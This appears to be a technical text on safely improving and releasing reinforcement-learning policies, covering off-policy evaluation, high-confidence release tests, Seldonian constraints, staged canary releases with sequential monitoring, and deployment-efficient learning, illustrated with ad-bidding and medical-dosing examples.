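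where μ is the average bid and σ its standard deviation. Let bids average $1.00 with a standard deviation of 10 cents, and let α be 1.12. The largest permitted change in the average is then about 1.1 cents, and it requires cutting the standard deviation by 5.5%. The next step can be only 94.5% as long, and so on. If the platform takes the largest step every week, the average bid never gets past about $1.20. Shorter steps use up less of the spread and can eventually go further, but they take many more weeks.

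A platform can get out of such a stall only by trying actions its current policy wouldn't take, which raises the question of how to explore safely. Repeated updates also increase the chance of having released a worse policy, since each round adds its own δ.

### A harmful baseline

All the guarantees on return are relative to the baseline, so they don't ensure that a new policy is good if the baseline is bad. For example, if the policy in use drains small advertisers' budgets, a successor that drains them slightly less still counts as a safe policy improvement.

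SPIBB can preserve a harmful habit because it is rare. Suppose a dosing policy gives a dangerous combination of drugs to 1 patient in 500, and the batch contains 20 such cases, all of which ended badly. With a threshold of 50, the combination counts as uncertain, so the new policy gives it just as often. The rule disregards small samples whether their outcomes are good or bad, although 20 bad outcomes out of 20 would convince any doctor to stop using the combination. The capped variant could drop it, but SPIBB's safety proof does not cover that variant.

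SPoRt's bound includes the baseline's violation rate. If the base policy breaks the rule in 9% of episodes, the bound for its successor can't be lower than 9%, so an owner who tolerates only 1% will know before training that this baseline is unsuitable. A fixed limit on expected cost also exposes an unsuitable baseline, because it applies to the policy in use as well as to its replacement.

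## Testing a candidate policy before and during its release

`train(D)` produces a candidate policy, and someone then has to decide whether to release it. The training run's estimates are weak evidence, so that person needs records that weren't used in training or, once the release begins, results from the new policy's first users.

### Reweighting old records

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a policy would perform from data that another policy gathered. Its basic tool is *importance sampling*, which counts an episode more heavily if the candidate π would have produced it more often than the old policy π_b did. For an episode of T steps, the weight w is a product of ratios, and the estimated return is the weighted average over n episodes:

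$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)}, \qquad \hat J(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i$$

Suppose the old bidding policy makes a high bid 20% of the time and a normal bid otherwise, and the candidate would make a high bid 30% of the time. A high bid has the ratio 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and a normal bid has 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. An episode with two high bids and one normal bid counts 1.97 times, and one with three normal bids counts 0.67 times. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the method needs no model of prices or competitors.

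The estimate is right on average if the recorded probabilities are correct and the old policy sometimes took every action that the candidate might take. If some of those actions never occurred, the estimate is too low, which is on the safe side for a return but dangerous for a cost. If the candidate would bid $3 half the time and no record contains a $3 bid, the estimate omits the harm from half its bids. An engineer can avoid this by scaling the cost to between 0 and 1, scoring each episode as 1 minus its cost, and requiring a minimum score. The missing bids then count as fully harmful.

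### The problem with long episodes

An estimate is of little use for a release decision without a margin of error. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and no ratio exceeds w_max, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives the margin

$$w_{max}^{\,T}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true return is below the estimate by no more than this margin. For a million episodes, δ = 0.05 and w_max = 1.5, the margin is about 0.002 if each episode has one step. If each has 20 steps, the largest possible weight is 1.5^20, or about 3,325, and the margin is about 4, which is too large to rule out any return on a scale from 0 to 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1.7 billion episodes. The number of steps is an exponent in this margin, as it was in SPoRt's bound on safety violations.

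Hoeffding's inequality uses only the largest possible weight and ignores how rare it is. In the bidding example, an episode reaches 3,325 only with 20 high bids in a row, which happens about once in 100 trillion episodes. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, proposed a lower bound that depends on the observed spread. It cuts every weighted return above a cap c down to c, and with m_c and s_c as the mean and standard deviation of the capped values, it is

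$$m_c \;-\; s_c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} \;-\; \frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

Capping can only lower the average, so the lower bound remains valid. In the bidding example with 20 steps, s_c is at most about 1.8. With a cap of 100, the margin falls from 4 to about 0.006, and the average barely changes.

That makes a 20-step test practical, but the improvement is lost in longer episodes. With 200 bids per episode, the standard deviation can reach about 430 without a cap, and the margin exceeds 1 again. A low cap would reduce the spread by discarding much of the estimated return.

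### High-confidence policy improvement

The same three researchers built a release test on this bound in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). The procedure, often abbreviated to HCPI, works as follows:

1. Put a fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate, favoring policies that look likely to pass the test.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return from the test set.
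4. Release the candidate if the bound reaches a required level ρ₋. Otherwise keep the current policy.

Unusually, the search in step 2 takes the later test into account. A candidate with a high estimated return but very uneven weights would probably fail the test, so one with a slightly lower estimated return and more even weights may be the better choice. When data are scarce, the search also mixes the candidate with the initial policy, and cross-validation sets the proportions.

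Step 3 has three options. The capped bound above needs no false assumptions, but it is very cautious. A t-test gives a tighter bound by assuming that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed. A bootstrap estimates the variation by repeatedly resampling the records. Thomas and colleagues call the t-test and bootstrap "semi-safe" because their error rates can exceed δ. On artificial data with the same kind of rare large values as importance weights, the capped bound made no errors in 100,000 trials, where 5% were allowed. The t-test's error rate was below 5% for small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% at all sample sizes.

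They also ran the procedure repeatedly on a small grid, on Mountain Car (a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill), and on an advertising simulation based on a large company's data. With δ = 0.05, the procedure wrongly approved a policy in under 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car and never on the other two. The advertising curves average only ten trials, so the absence of errors there is weak evidence.

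A cautious test can miss improvements, however. In a single update on Mountain Car, the capped bound never approved a change with 50 episodes and needed about 900 to find a safe improvement. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) reports a more severe case, in one-step decisions about whom to treat, where a test of this type approved no candidates even though at least half were better than the policy in use. When Laroche and colleagues compared HCPI with SPIBB, they set δ between 0.9 and 1, which means at most 10% confidence, so their results are little evidence of how well HCPI works as a safety test.

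The required level ρ₋ can also introduce error when it is meant to equal the current policy's return, because that return must be estimated. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024), which applies the rule to self-driving cars, replaces the current policy when the candidate's lower bound exceeds an estimate of the current policy's performance. If that estimate is too low by chance, a slightly worse candidate can pass more often than δ allows.

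Cho and colleagues avoid this by testing the difference between the two policies directly. In their setting, a policy treats everyone whose score is above a cutoff, so two policies differ only for people whose scores lie between the two cutoffs, and the comparison leaves out everyone else. They also replace plain importance sampling with a more precise estimator. At a 5% error level, their tests approved candidates more than twice as often as a t-test version of HCPI on two artificial datasets, and 50% more often on data from a French job-counselling experiment. The error guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

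### Tests that may return no solution

When no candidate passes, Thomas and colleagues' algorithm returns "No Solution Found". Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, generalise this into what they call the Seldonian framework, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines a measure of undesirable behaviour g, which is positive when a policy is unacceptable, and the algorithm a must satisfy

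$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

"No solution found" counts as acceptable. The measure can be something other than the return. For example, g can be the expected cost minus the limit d. A user can impose several such conditions, each with its own δ.

One demonstration of the Seldonian approach adjusts insulin doses before meals for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A new dosing rule must not make dangerously low blood sugar more common. Ordinary training often proposed rules that did, even though the reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian version never proposed such a rule in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. The researchers present this as a proof of principle, not as a dosing rule for patients.

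The δ in the formula bounds how often the whole procedure returns an unacceptable policy, not the share of released policies that are unacceptable. With δ = 0.05, that share can be more than 5%. Suppose 40 of 50 candidates are slightly over the limit and 10 are under it, and the test passes 5% of those over and 30% of those under. It releases two bad policies and three good ones, so 40% of the releases are bad even though the test meets its guarantee. A pass is therefore weaker evidence on a platform whose training usually produces poor candidates.

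*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the same test to language models. The candidate answers held-out prompts, a learned cost model scores the answers for harm, and a t-test gives an upper bound on their average score. The test needs no importance weights because the candidate can write new answers to old prompts without any user seeing them. A bidding policy can't be tested this way because nobody knows how a past auction would have turned out with a different bid.

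With δ = 0.1, the procedure returned no unsafe model in 30 trials. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, just within the 10% that the guarantee allows. Every candidate passed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would have stopped an unsafe one. Safety was scored by a learned cost model, and the guarantee assumes that prompts after release resemble those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

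Rejecting a whole candidate can discard good changes. For one-step decisions such as whether to treat a patient, *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm for learning a policy that can abstain. The algorithm uses half the data to find the best policy and others that do almost as well. It lets each of the others abstain wherever it disagrees with the best one, then uses the second half of the data to choose among the resulting policies. The existing policy can then decide the cases where the new one abstains.

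### What a model adds

A model can predict the result of actions that are rare in the records. The simplest approach is to run the candidate in a learned simulator and average its returns. The estimate varies much less because there are no weights to multiply. But it is wrong wherever the model is wrong, and simulating more episodes doesn't correct it.

A *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses weighted records to correct it. With q̂(s, a) as the predicted reward and q̂(s, π) as its average over the candidate's actions, the one-step version is

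$$\hat J_{DR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat q(s_i,\pi) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

The doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the model or the weights are right. Suppose the old policy makes a high bid 10% of the time, the candidate always makes one, and a high bid earns $0.80 on average. A wrong model predicts $1.00, and a faulty log gives the old policy's probability as 20%. The table shows the average estimate in each case.

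| Method | Both right | Wrong model | Wrong log | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Model alone | $0.80 | $1.00 | $0.80 | $1.00 |
| Doubly robust | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.80 | $0.90 |

The correction is also less noisy, because the weights multiply only the model's errors. If earnings from high bids have a standard deviation of 10 cents, the standard deviation per record is about $2.42 under importance sampling, $0.32 under the doubly robust method with the right model, and $0.68 with the wrong one. The amount of data needed grows with the square of this standard deviation, so the right model reduces it by a factor of nearly 60 compared with importance sampling. But if a high bid pays $4 a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise, most of the noise comes from the payment, and even a perfect model hardly reduces it.

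The usual doubly robust estimator still multiplies weights across steps, so it reduces the problem of long episodes but doesn't remove it. Some newer estimators replace this product with the ratio of how often each policy visits a given state and action, the same ratio Ko and colleagues use to measure coverage. These estimators avoid exponential growth with episode length, but only where the Markov property holds.

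*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) ranks estimators under a correct model and finds that the ranking reverses when the model is wrong. An owner therefore can't pick the best method from a benchmark alone. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests confidence intervals in small environments where the policy's true value is known. When the data came from the target policy, intervals from a learned model were often shorter than those from other methods and contained the true value about as often as intended. With data from another policy, all the intervals became much wider, especially in small samples.

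The lower end of the interval for a candidate policy's value should be above the required value. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that a narrow interval centred above the old policy's value indicates a safe deployment. This is a little too lenient, because nearly half of such an interval can lie below the old value.

### Many tests and many candidates

A 5% chance of error is reasonable for a single test, but as the earlier example of weekly releases showed, 52 independent tests can have a 93% chance of at least one error. Dividing δ by 52 for each test keeps the risk for the whole year at or below 5%. With Hoeffding's bound, each test then needs about 2.3 times as much data for the same margin, because the margin depends on δ only through the logarithm of 1/δ.

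A platform that runs indefinitely can't divide its total error allowance δ by the number of rounds, because that number isn't known. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), which uses an HCPI-style test for systems of several agents, gives round κ an allowance of δ/2^κ. These allowances never add up to more than δ, but they shrink so fast that the 52nd test needs 13 times the data of a single test at δ = 5%. An allowance of δ/(κ(κ+1)) keeps the same limit and needs only about 3.6 times the data in that round.

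The original HCPI paper bounded the chance of at least one error in k rounds by 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects this bound to kδ, which for ten rounds at δ = 5% is 50% instead of 10%. He adds that the slightly tighter bound for independent tests, 1 − (1 − δ)^k, is unproven for that algorithm because its rounds share training data.

Sharing test data is a more serious problem. Suppose a policy was released because of its results on last month's test set, and it then gathered training data that shaped this week's candidate. If the new candidate is tested on that same set, the result is no longer independent evidence. Thomas and colleagues describe this problem but accept it because they expect the bias to be small and the benefit of a larger test set to outweigh it. Their experiments with repeated updates keep the old test data, while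 their theory covers the version that discards them.

A platform with millions of records a week has less reason to accept the leak. It can test each candidate on fresh records, then add those records to the training set. Each test then has an error rate of at most δ whatever happened in earlier rounds, so the formula for independent tests gives an upper limit.

Testing several candidates in the same week raises the chance that a worse policy passes. If 20 candidates are all slightly worse than the current policy, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass 64% of the time. The highest estimate among the candidates also tends to be too high. If all 20 are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of one cent, the highest will be about 1.9 cents too high on average.

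HCPI avoids this by testing only one candidate, but then a poor choice in the search can waste the whole round. Dividing δ by 20 is safe but takes about twice the data. Cho and colleagues make a smaller correction that accounts for how similar the candidates are. Policies with cutoffs of 50 and 51 treat almost the same people, so their estimates have almost the same errors, and testing both adds little risk.

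### Releasing to a small share of users

Even a well-run offline test relies on evidence about the past. Thomas and colleagues note that their guarantees become approximate if the environment changes. According to *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), Chandak and co-authors extended Seldonian tests to changing environments in 2020. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) credits Giguere and co-authors with extending them to changes in the population in 2022.

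A few live episodes can be more informative than a large archive. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) studies problems in which the archive needed to evaluate a policy grows exponentially with episode length. In its test problem, 24 episodes from the target policy are enough for an error rate of 5%, whatever their length. The problem is artificial, and a real release needs far more than 24 episodes, but the number needed still doesn't have to grow exponentially with episode length.

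Software companies already release new versions this way. In a *canary release*, a small random share of users gets the new version while a comparable group gets the old one. Both groups use the service at the same time, so a change in prices or customers affects them equally. This is fairer than comparing this week's new policy with last week's old one. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes canary releases at Netflix.

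Checking an ordinary test's results early and often, as engineers naturally want to, is a mistake because every extra look is another chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate for a single look has a rate of about 19% over ten equally spaced looks. After finding that developers did this repeatedly with Netflix's older tests, Lindon and colleagues developed *sequential* tests, whose false-alarm rate stays within its set limit however often someone looks.

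A simple sequential test for the 1% harm limit keeps a running score, starting at 1. Each harmful episode multiplies the score by 1.2, and each harmless one multiplies it by 0.988/0.99, or about 0.998. If the true harm rate is 1% or less, the score doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The engineer can therefore check the score after every episode and withdraw the policy as soon as it reaches 20. For a policy with a true harm rate of 1.2%, this takes about 16,000 episodes on average. By then, the policy has caused about 32 more harmful episodes than the limit allows, compared with 20,000 more over a full round.

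On a platform with 10 million episodes a week, a 1% share reaches 16,000 episodes in just over a day. The full traffic would reach that number in about 16 minutes, with the same excess harm. So if harm is visible immediately, releasing to a small share doesn't reduce the damage much. It helps mainly when harm takes time to show up. If that takes three days, a full release runs 4.3 million episodes before the first result arrives and causes about 8,600 excess cases, while a 1% release causes about 86.

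### When to stop, and what to measure

The absence of an alarm is not evidence that the policy is safe, because the score above may not have had enough episodes to reach 20. The platform can test the opposite claim, that the harm rate is 1% or more, with a second score that falls with each harmful episode and rises with each harmless one. For a policy with a true harm rate of 0.8%, a suitable version of this score reaches 20 after about 14,000 episodes on average. The platform can widen the release when the second score reaches 20 and withdraw the policy when the first does.

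If the true rate is almost exactly 1%, both tests may continue for a very long time. Lindon and colleagues add a rule that ends the test once any difference between the versions is probably too small to matter. The engineer chooses that tolerance, which also sets the maximum sample size in advance. On a platform with weekly releases, engineers can keep a candidate at a 1% release or drop it if it hasn't qualified for a wider one by Sunday.

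The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of test. Netflix tracks how long a film takes to start after a viewer presses play. A new version can leave the average delay unchanged and still make a few viewers wait much longer, so Lindon and colleagues compare the whole distribution of delays. On the bidding platform, such a comparison would reveal policy A's $80 overspend on one day in a hundred.

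Testing everything is slower, though. With the simplest version of their method, which allows a single look at the data, the two confidence bands need about 88,000 advertiser-days in each group to separate on a difference of one percentage point. A monitor that checks only for overspends above $2 would flag policy A within a few hundred days. It makes sense to use narrow monitors for known dangers and a broad one for unexpected problems, as long as they share one error budget. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) provides a sequential test for counts of events such as software errors, which suits narrow monitors.

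### What rollback changes in the loop

In the loop from the first section, each policy stays unchanged until it has produced N records. This is no longer true with staged release and rollback. In a week's batch, 1% of the records might come from the new policy and 99% from the old one, or the first two days might come from the new policy and the next five from the old. The environment now interacts with a system made up of the candidate, the monitor and the fallback.

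This makes deployments safer, but the records need more care. Each must include which policy chose the action and with what probability, or importance sampling will use the wrong ratios. Rollback can also bias the data. If the platform withdraws a policy after a run of bad luck, the policy looks worse in the records than it is, and no new data will correct the error. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the platform would withdraw up to 2.6 acceptable policies a year this way.

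Rollback also requires a good policy to return to. Keeping the old version available is usually simple, and OpenAI returned to an earlier GPT-4o after a faulty update in 2025, but the previous policy hasn't always been tested. If a treatment takes 13 weeks to show results and the policy changes every week, then 12 newer policies are already out when the first results for a policy arrive. If those results are bad, going back one version from the current one won't help, because that version has no results yet either. The fallback has to be old enough to have complete outcomes.

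A canary release easily misses rare harm. In the earlier example of a policy with three accidents per million episodes against a limit of one, strong evidence took about 3 million episodes. If the canary release receives 1% of 10 million weekly episodes, collecting that many takes 30 weeks. A platform that widens the release after one week without accidents has almost no evidence about how often they occur.

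Some harm appears only when everyone has the new policy. If 1% of an advertiser's bids go up, competitors may not notice, but if all of them go up, market prices may rise too. Cho and colleagues, like most researchers who use randomised comparisons, assume that the treatment of one person doesn't affect another. Auctions break this assumption, so auction owners need to keep monitoring as the share of bids under the new policy grows from 1% to 10% and beyond. Even then, the comparison may miss the price rise, because the comparison group may be paying the higher prices too.

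Finally, the old policy may not work as well as before when it returns. If the candidate has emptied the advertisers' budgets by Wednesday, the old policy has to bid in a situation that its records never contained. A patient injured by a bad dosing rule may need a different treatment from the one that was right on Monday. Preventing this kind of harm depends mostly on the limits built around the policy and the test before release.

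## How many deployments learning needs, and how to explore in them safely

Every new policy needs testing, a staged release and monitoring, so a method that learns a task with five policies requires far less checking than one that needs five hundred. But with so few policies, each round has to collect more new information. This requires deliberately taking unfamiliar actions, whose harm is the hardest to predict.

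### BREMEN: learning from five to ten deployments

Matsushima and colleagues designed BREMEN (Behavior-Regularized Model-ENsemble) to learn a task from scratch with very few deployments. After each one, its version of `train(D)` works as follows:

1. Train five neural networks on all the records so far. Each learns to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Train another network on the latest batch alone to imitate the policy that has just run.
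3. Use this clone as the starting point for the new policy.
4. Run the policy inside the learned models, picking one of the five at random for every step, and improve it a little using the simulated results.
5. Repeat step 4 several thousand times, with a limit on how much the policy may change each time.

Switching models at every step makes it harder for the policy to exploit any one model's mistakes. Starting from the clone keeps the policy near the latest records, where the models are most accurate.

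Many small steps can still add up to a large one, as Nadjahi and colleagues warned about updates on a fixed dataset. For an idealised version of BREMEN, Matsushima and colleagues prove a bound on the total distance from the policy that gathered the data, which in simplified notation is

$$\epsilon_\pi \le \epsilon_{clone} + T\sqrt{s/2}$$

Here ε_clone is the clone's distance from the policy it imitates, T is the number of updates, and s is the largest change allowed in each update, measured by KL divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions). On three of the four test tasks, s was 0.05, so each update can add as much as 0.16 to the distance. The distance can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative after seven updates. BREMEN makes at least 2,000 updates per round.

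The evidence that the policy stays close is therefore experimental. The team measured the divergence between each new policy and the last deployed one, and found it smaller with BREMEN than with variants that replaced the clone with an explicit penalty for moving away.

The tests used four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Ant and HalfCheetah got five deployments each, and Hopper and Walker2d got ten. Each deployment produced either 100,000 or 200,000 records, so a full run used between 500,000 and 2 million. The team averaged the results over five random seeds.

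BREMEN learned these tasks, but BCQ and BRAC, two offline methods that the team reran after every round, often stalled, as did SAC and ME-TRPO under the same limit on deployments. Careless tuning probably doesn't explain the SAC and ME-TRPO results, because the team had searched for good settings for both. BREMEN even did better than ordinary ME-TRPO, which changes its policy hundreds of times.

But ordinary SAC, with no limit on deployments, learned much more from the same number of records, and its final policies were sometimes better. BREMEN needs fewer deployments but more data, so it suits a platform with millions of records a week and is a poor choice for a clinic with forty patients.

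### Why the offline methods failed

Matsushima and colleagues also trained each method once on a single stored dataset, and those results help explain the failures. The table shows the average return on HalfCheetah for three dataset sizes.

| Method | 1,000,000 records | 100,000 records | 50,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that gathered the data | 4,126 | 4,066 | 4,138 |
| Clone of that policy | 4,281 | 4,266 | 4,230 |
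| BCQ | 5,783 | 3,915 | 1,319 |
| BRAC | 7,192 | 2,505 | −597 |
| ME-TRPO, offline | 1,804 | 2 | −73 |
| BREMEN | 8,055 | 6,095 | 5,823 |

With a million records, BCQ and BRAC improved on the policy that gathered the data. With 50,000, they made it far worse, and a loop that repeats such an update has little to build on. (The pattern is less clear on Walker2d, where BCQ slightly beat BREMEN with 100,000 records.)

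ME-TRPO also trains inside several learned models and limits each update, but it doesn't start from a clone. Its poor results suggest that the clone accounts for much of BREMEN's advantage. But the clone is useful only if the old policy is worth copying. On Ant, with a million records from random actions, BREMEN reached a return of 905 and offline ME-TRPO reached 2,221. A learner that starts from a random policy and stays close to it needs several rounds to move far from it.

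BREMEN explores by adding a little random noise to every action. This works on tasks that reward forward movement at every step, because a slightly faster stride immediately earns slightly more reward. It would be much less effective on tasks that give a reward only after a long series of correct actions.

The experiments had no cost signal and no safety limit. Hopper and Walker2d could fall any number of times, since each fall only ended a simulated episode. Matsushima and colleagues acknowledge that even a few deployments may be risky and consider safe, efficient learning from scratch an open problem. Their count of five to ten deployments also excludes the runs they used to compare settings for each task, which would have been deployments too on a real machine.

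### A definition of deployment complexity

Huang and colleagues determine whether a better algorithm could learn any task in five rounds when the tasks are *linear* Markov decision processes. In these, the reward and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of d known features of the state and action, and the learner doesn't know the weights. In this part, d is the number of features, not the cost limit. Each episode has H steps.

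An algorithm has *deployment complexity* K if, on every problem of this kind, it meets two conditions after K deployments of at most N episodes each:

- With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected return of its final policy is within ε of the best possible.
- N grows no faster than a polynomial in d, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ), and the learner fixes it in advance.

Without the limit on N, a single deployment would always be enough, because the learner could try everything. A bidding policy that chooses among three bids every hour, for example, has 3^24, or about 280 billion, ways to bid through a day. With 10 million episodes a week, a platform would need a single deployment lasting more than 500 years to try each one once.

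The second condition also requires rounds of similar size. Earlier theory on "low switching cost" let the learner decide after each episode whether to change its policy. Huang and colleagues consider this impractical because preparing a new policy takes time and a platform can't replace one the moment enough data arrives.

### Why more data cannot replace more rounds

Huang and colleagues prove two lower bounds. If every deployed policy is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same situation, the worst case requires

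$$K = \Omega(dH)$$

deployments. If the learner may deploy any policy, including a random mixture, the worst case requires

$$K = \Omega\!\left(\frac{H}{\lceil \log_d (NH) \rceil}\right)$$

The symbol Ω means "at least some constant multiple of".

A combination lock shows where the two bounds come from. The lock has 1,000 positions with ten possible digits each, and a single wrong digit ends the episode. A deterministic policy enters the same digits every time, so all 10 million episodes of a round fail at the same position. Each round rules out only one digit, so opening the lock may take close to 10,000 rounds, or about ten for each position.

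A policy that enters random digits does much better. About one episode in 10 million gets the first seven right, so a single round reveals about seven positions. The next policy enters those seven correctly and guesses from there. At this rate, opening the lock takes about 143 rounds. Running a hundred times as many episodes per round would reveal only two more positions, because each further position cuts the number of successful guesses by a factor of ten. This is why N appears inside a logarithm in the second bound.

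A learner that changes its policy after every episode can open the same lock in fewer than 10,000 episodes by testing one digit at a time. The semi-batch learner uses about 1.4 billion episodes. Its policy can't change until a round ends, so most episodes in each round repeat mistakes that earlier episodes in that round have already revealed.

Real tasks can have this structure, as when patients drop out after an ineffective first stage of treatment. Huang and colleagues also mention the video game Breakout, where a player who keeps losing the ball early never sees a screen with most of the bricks gone. Breakout's rules don't change from one step to the next, but a version of the lower bound still holds for such problems, with the smaller of d and H in place of H.

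The bounds describe the worst case, and many tasks are far easier. BREMEN needed only five or ten rounds on robot tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, helped by a reward at every step. A bidding platform also starts with records of complete days from its existing policy, so it doesn't have to use its first deployment to learn how to reach the evening. But those records may lack evenings that follow unusual mornings.

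### Algorithms that come close to the bounds

Huang and colleagues' two algorithms both explore an episode from front to back, as the lock suggests. The first deploys deterministic policies. It adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions that the data leave uncertain, and explores the first step of the episode until the remaining uncertainty is small enough. Then it does the same for each later step in turn.

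The number of rounds is c·dH + 1, and the engineer can choose c. A larger c means more rounds but less data in each. Halving the permitted error ε multiplies the required N by 16 when c = 2 and by about 5.3 when c = 6. As c grows, the factor approaches 4, so extra rounds eventually save little data.

The second algorithm needs only H rounds because each round explores one step of the episode completely. Before round h, it uses the records of the first h − 1 steps to plan a mixture of policies that together cover every direction at step h. A direction is a combination of features, such as a high bid late in the day with little money left. The hard part is finding this mixture without interacting with the environment again.

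The drawback is the amount of data needed. N depends on a coefficient ν, at most 1, which measures how well any policy can reach the hardest-to-reach direction. One term in the required N grows as 1/ν^14, so halving ν multiplies that term by 16,384. The result is polynomial, as the definition requires, but it can still be far more data than any service will ever have.

Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, keep the number of rounds at H and remove such a coefficient from the main part of the data requirement. Apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms, their algorithm needs

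$$\frac{d^2H^5}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes in total. Take ten features, 24 hourly bids with a reward between 0 and 1 for each, and a permitted error of 1% of the maximum return, so ε = 0.24. The formula then gives about 14 billion episodes, or 580 million per round. At 10 million episodes a week, each of the 24 rounds would last more than a year. The figure ignores constants and describes the worst case, so it isn't a forecast for a real platform, but it does show how far the theory is from practical batch sizes.

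Qiao and Wang also show that learning with few deployments cannot achieve the lowest possible *regret*, the total return lost during learning compared with always using the best policy. This is plausible because optimal regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, which is about 23,000 for a year of 520 million episodes. With 52 equal rounds, the first policy handles 10 million episodes. If it loses 0.01 per episode, the total loss is already 100,000 after one week. Having only 52 policies to check means accepting such losses, though a good starting policy makes them smaller.

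None of these algorithms avoids harm. The two that explore in H rounds do not use the reward while gathering data, so that the data can later be used with any reward the owner chooses. They try to reach every situation that any policy can reach, including a budget spent by noon on a bidding platform or an overdose in a hospital.

### Mixing a cautious policy with an exploratory one

Learning needs unfamiliar states and safety mostly avoids them, which is why the safety requirement of Huang and colleagues lets the return fall by up to ε per round. They also propose a simple way to use that tolerance. In each round, they train two policies on all the data. One is cautious and comes from an offline method such as SPIBB. The other is exploratory and comes from an algorithm like those above. At the start of each episode, the system picks the exploratory policy with probability α and follows its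 choice to the end:

$$\pi_k = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{cautious} + \alpha\,\pi_{exploratory}$$

Suppose the current policy returns 0.78, the new cautious policy returns 0.80 and the exploratory one 0.20. With α = 0.05, the mixture returns

$$0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.77$$

This is 0.01 below the current policy, so it passes if ε is at least 0.01. In general, the largest permitted share is

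$$\alpha_{max} = \frac{J(\pi_{cautious}) - J(\pi_{k-1}) + \varepsilon}{J(\pi_{cautious}) - J(\pi_{exploratory})}$$

The improvement in the cautious policy offsets some of the return lost to exploration. Even with ε = 0, the platform could explore in 3.3% of episodes and still match its current return of 0.78.

The mixture needs more data, because only a share α of the episodes in each round use the exploratory policy. Huang and colleagues multiply the size of each round by about 1/α, which is 20 in the example. If the exploratory policy needs 500,000 episodes, the round needs 10 million. A large platform collects that many in a week, but a trial that would otherwise enrol 200 patients would need 4,000.

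Choosing between the policies once per episode is better than choosing at every step, because deep exploration requires following one plan for many steps, as the lock shows. If a bidding policy explored with probability 5% in each of 24 hours, 71% of days would contain at least one exploratory bid, but the chance of exploring in all of the first five hours would be about one in three million.

The formula for the largest share depends on the exploratory policy's return, which is uncertain because the policy goes where there are few records. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the owner can assume the worst case, a return of 0. The permitted share in the example then falls from 5% to 3.75%, and the requirement holds however badly the exploration goes. The owner still needs a reliable estimate of the cautious policy's return, and the guarantees of offline methods like SPIBB are often too loose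 to provide one.

The share can also rise gradually because small permitted declines add up. If neither policy improves, the rule allows a share of 6.7% in the next round and 8.3% in the one after, unless the owner also compares each mixture with a fixed older policy.

### An average that hides 500,000 episodes

The return of 0.77 is an average over the policies in the round, but each episode runs only one of them. In a round of 10 million episodes, 500,000 run a policy with an expected return of 0.20, and the people in those episodes don't benefit from the 9.5 million that go well.

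A limit on average harm has the same weakness. Suppose the cautious policy harms 0.5% of users and the exploratory policy harms 10%. With α = 0.05, the overall rate is 0.975%, below a limit of 1%. But the exploratory episodes account for 50,000 of the 97,500 harmful ones, and each person who gets the exploratory policy faces 20 times the risk of everyone else. If the owner doesn't know the exploratory policy's harm rate and assumes the worst, 100%, α can be at most about 0.005 under the same limit.

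Where a refund can't make up for the harm, the exploratory policy has to meet the safety requirement by itself.

The algorithm with deterministic policies offers a partial remedy. While it explores the first h steps of an episode, its guarantee doesn't depend on the later steps. Huang and colleagues fill those steps with random actions in their pseudocode but note that any policy would do. A platform could explore until ten in the morning and then return to the cautious policy. This shortens the risky part of the episode, although the cautious policy may have to run on a lower budget than it ever has before.

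### Ten different policies, all close to the data

Najib and colleagues explore with a group of policies that must differ from one another but stay close to what the system already does. Their method learns a model of the machine from all the records so far and trains ten policies inside that model. The training objective combines the reward with a safety term and a diversity term. The method then runs all ten policies on the machine, adds the new records to the dataset, and repeats the process.

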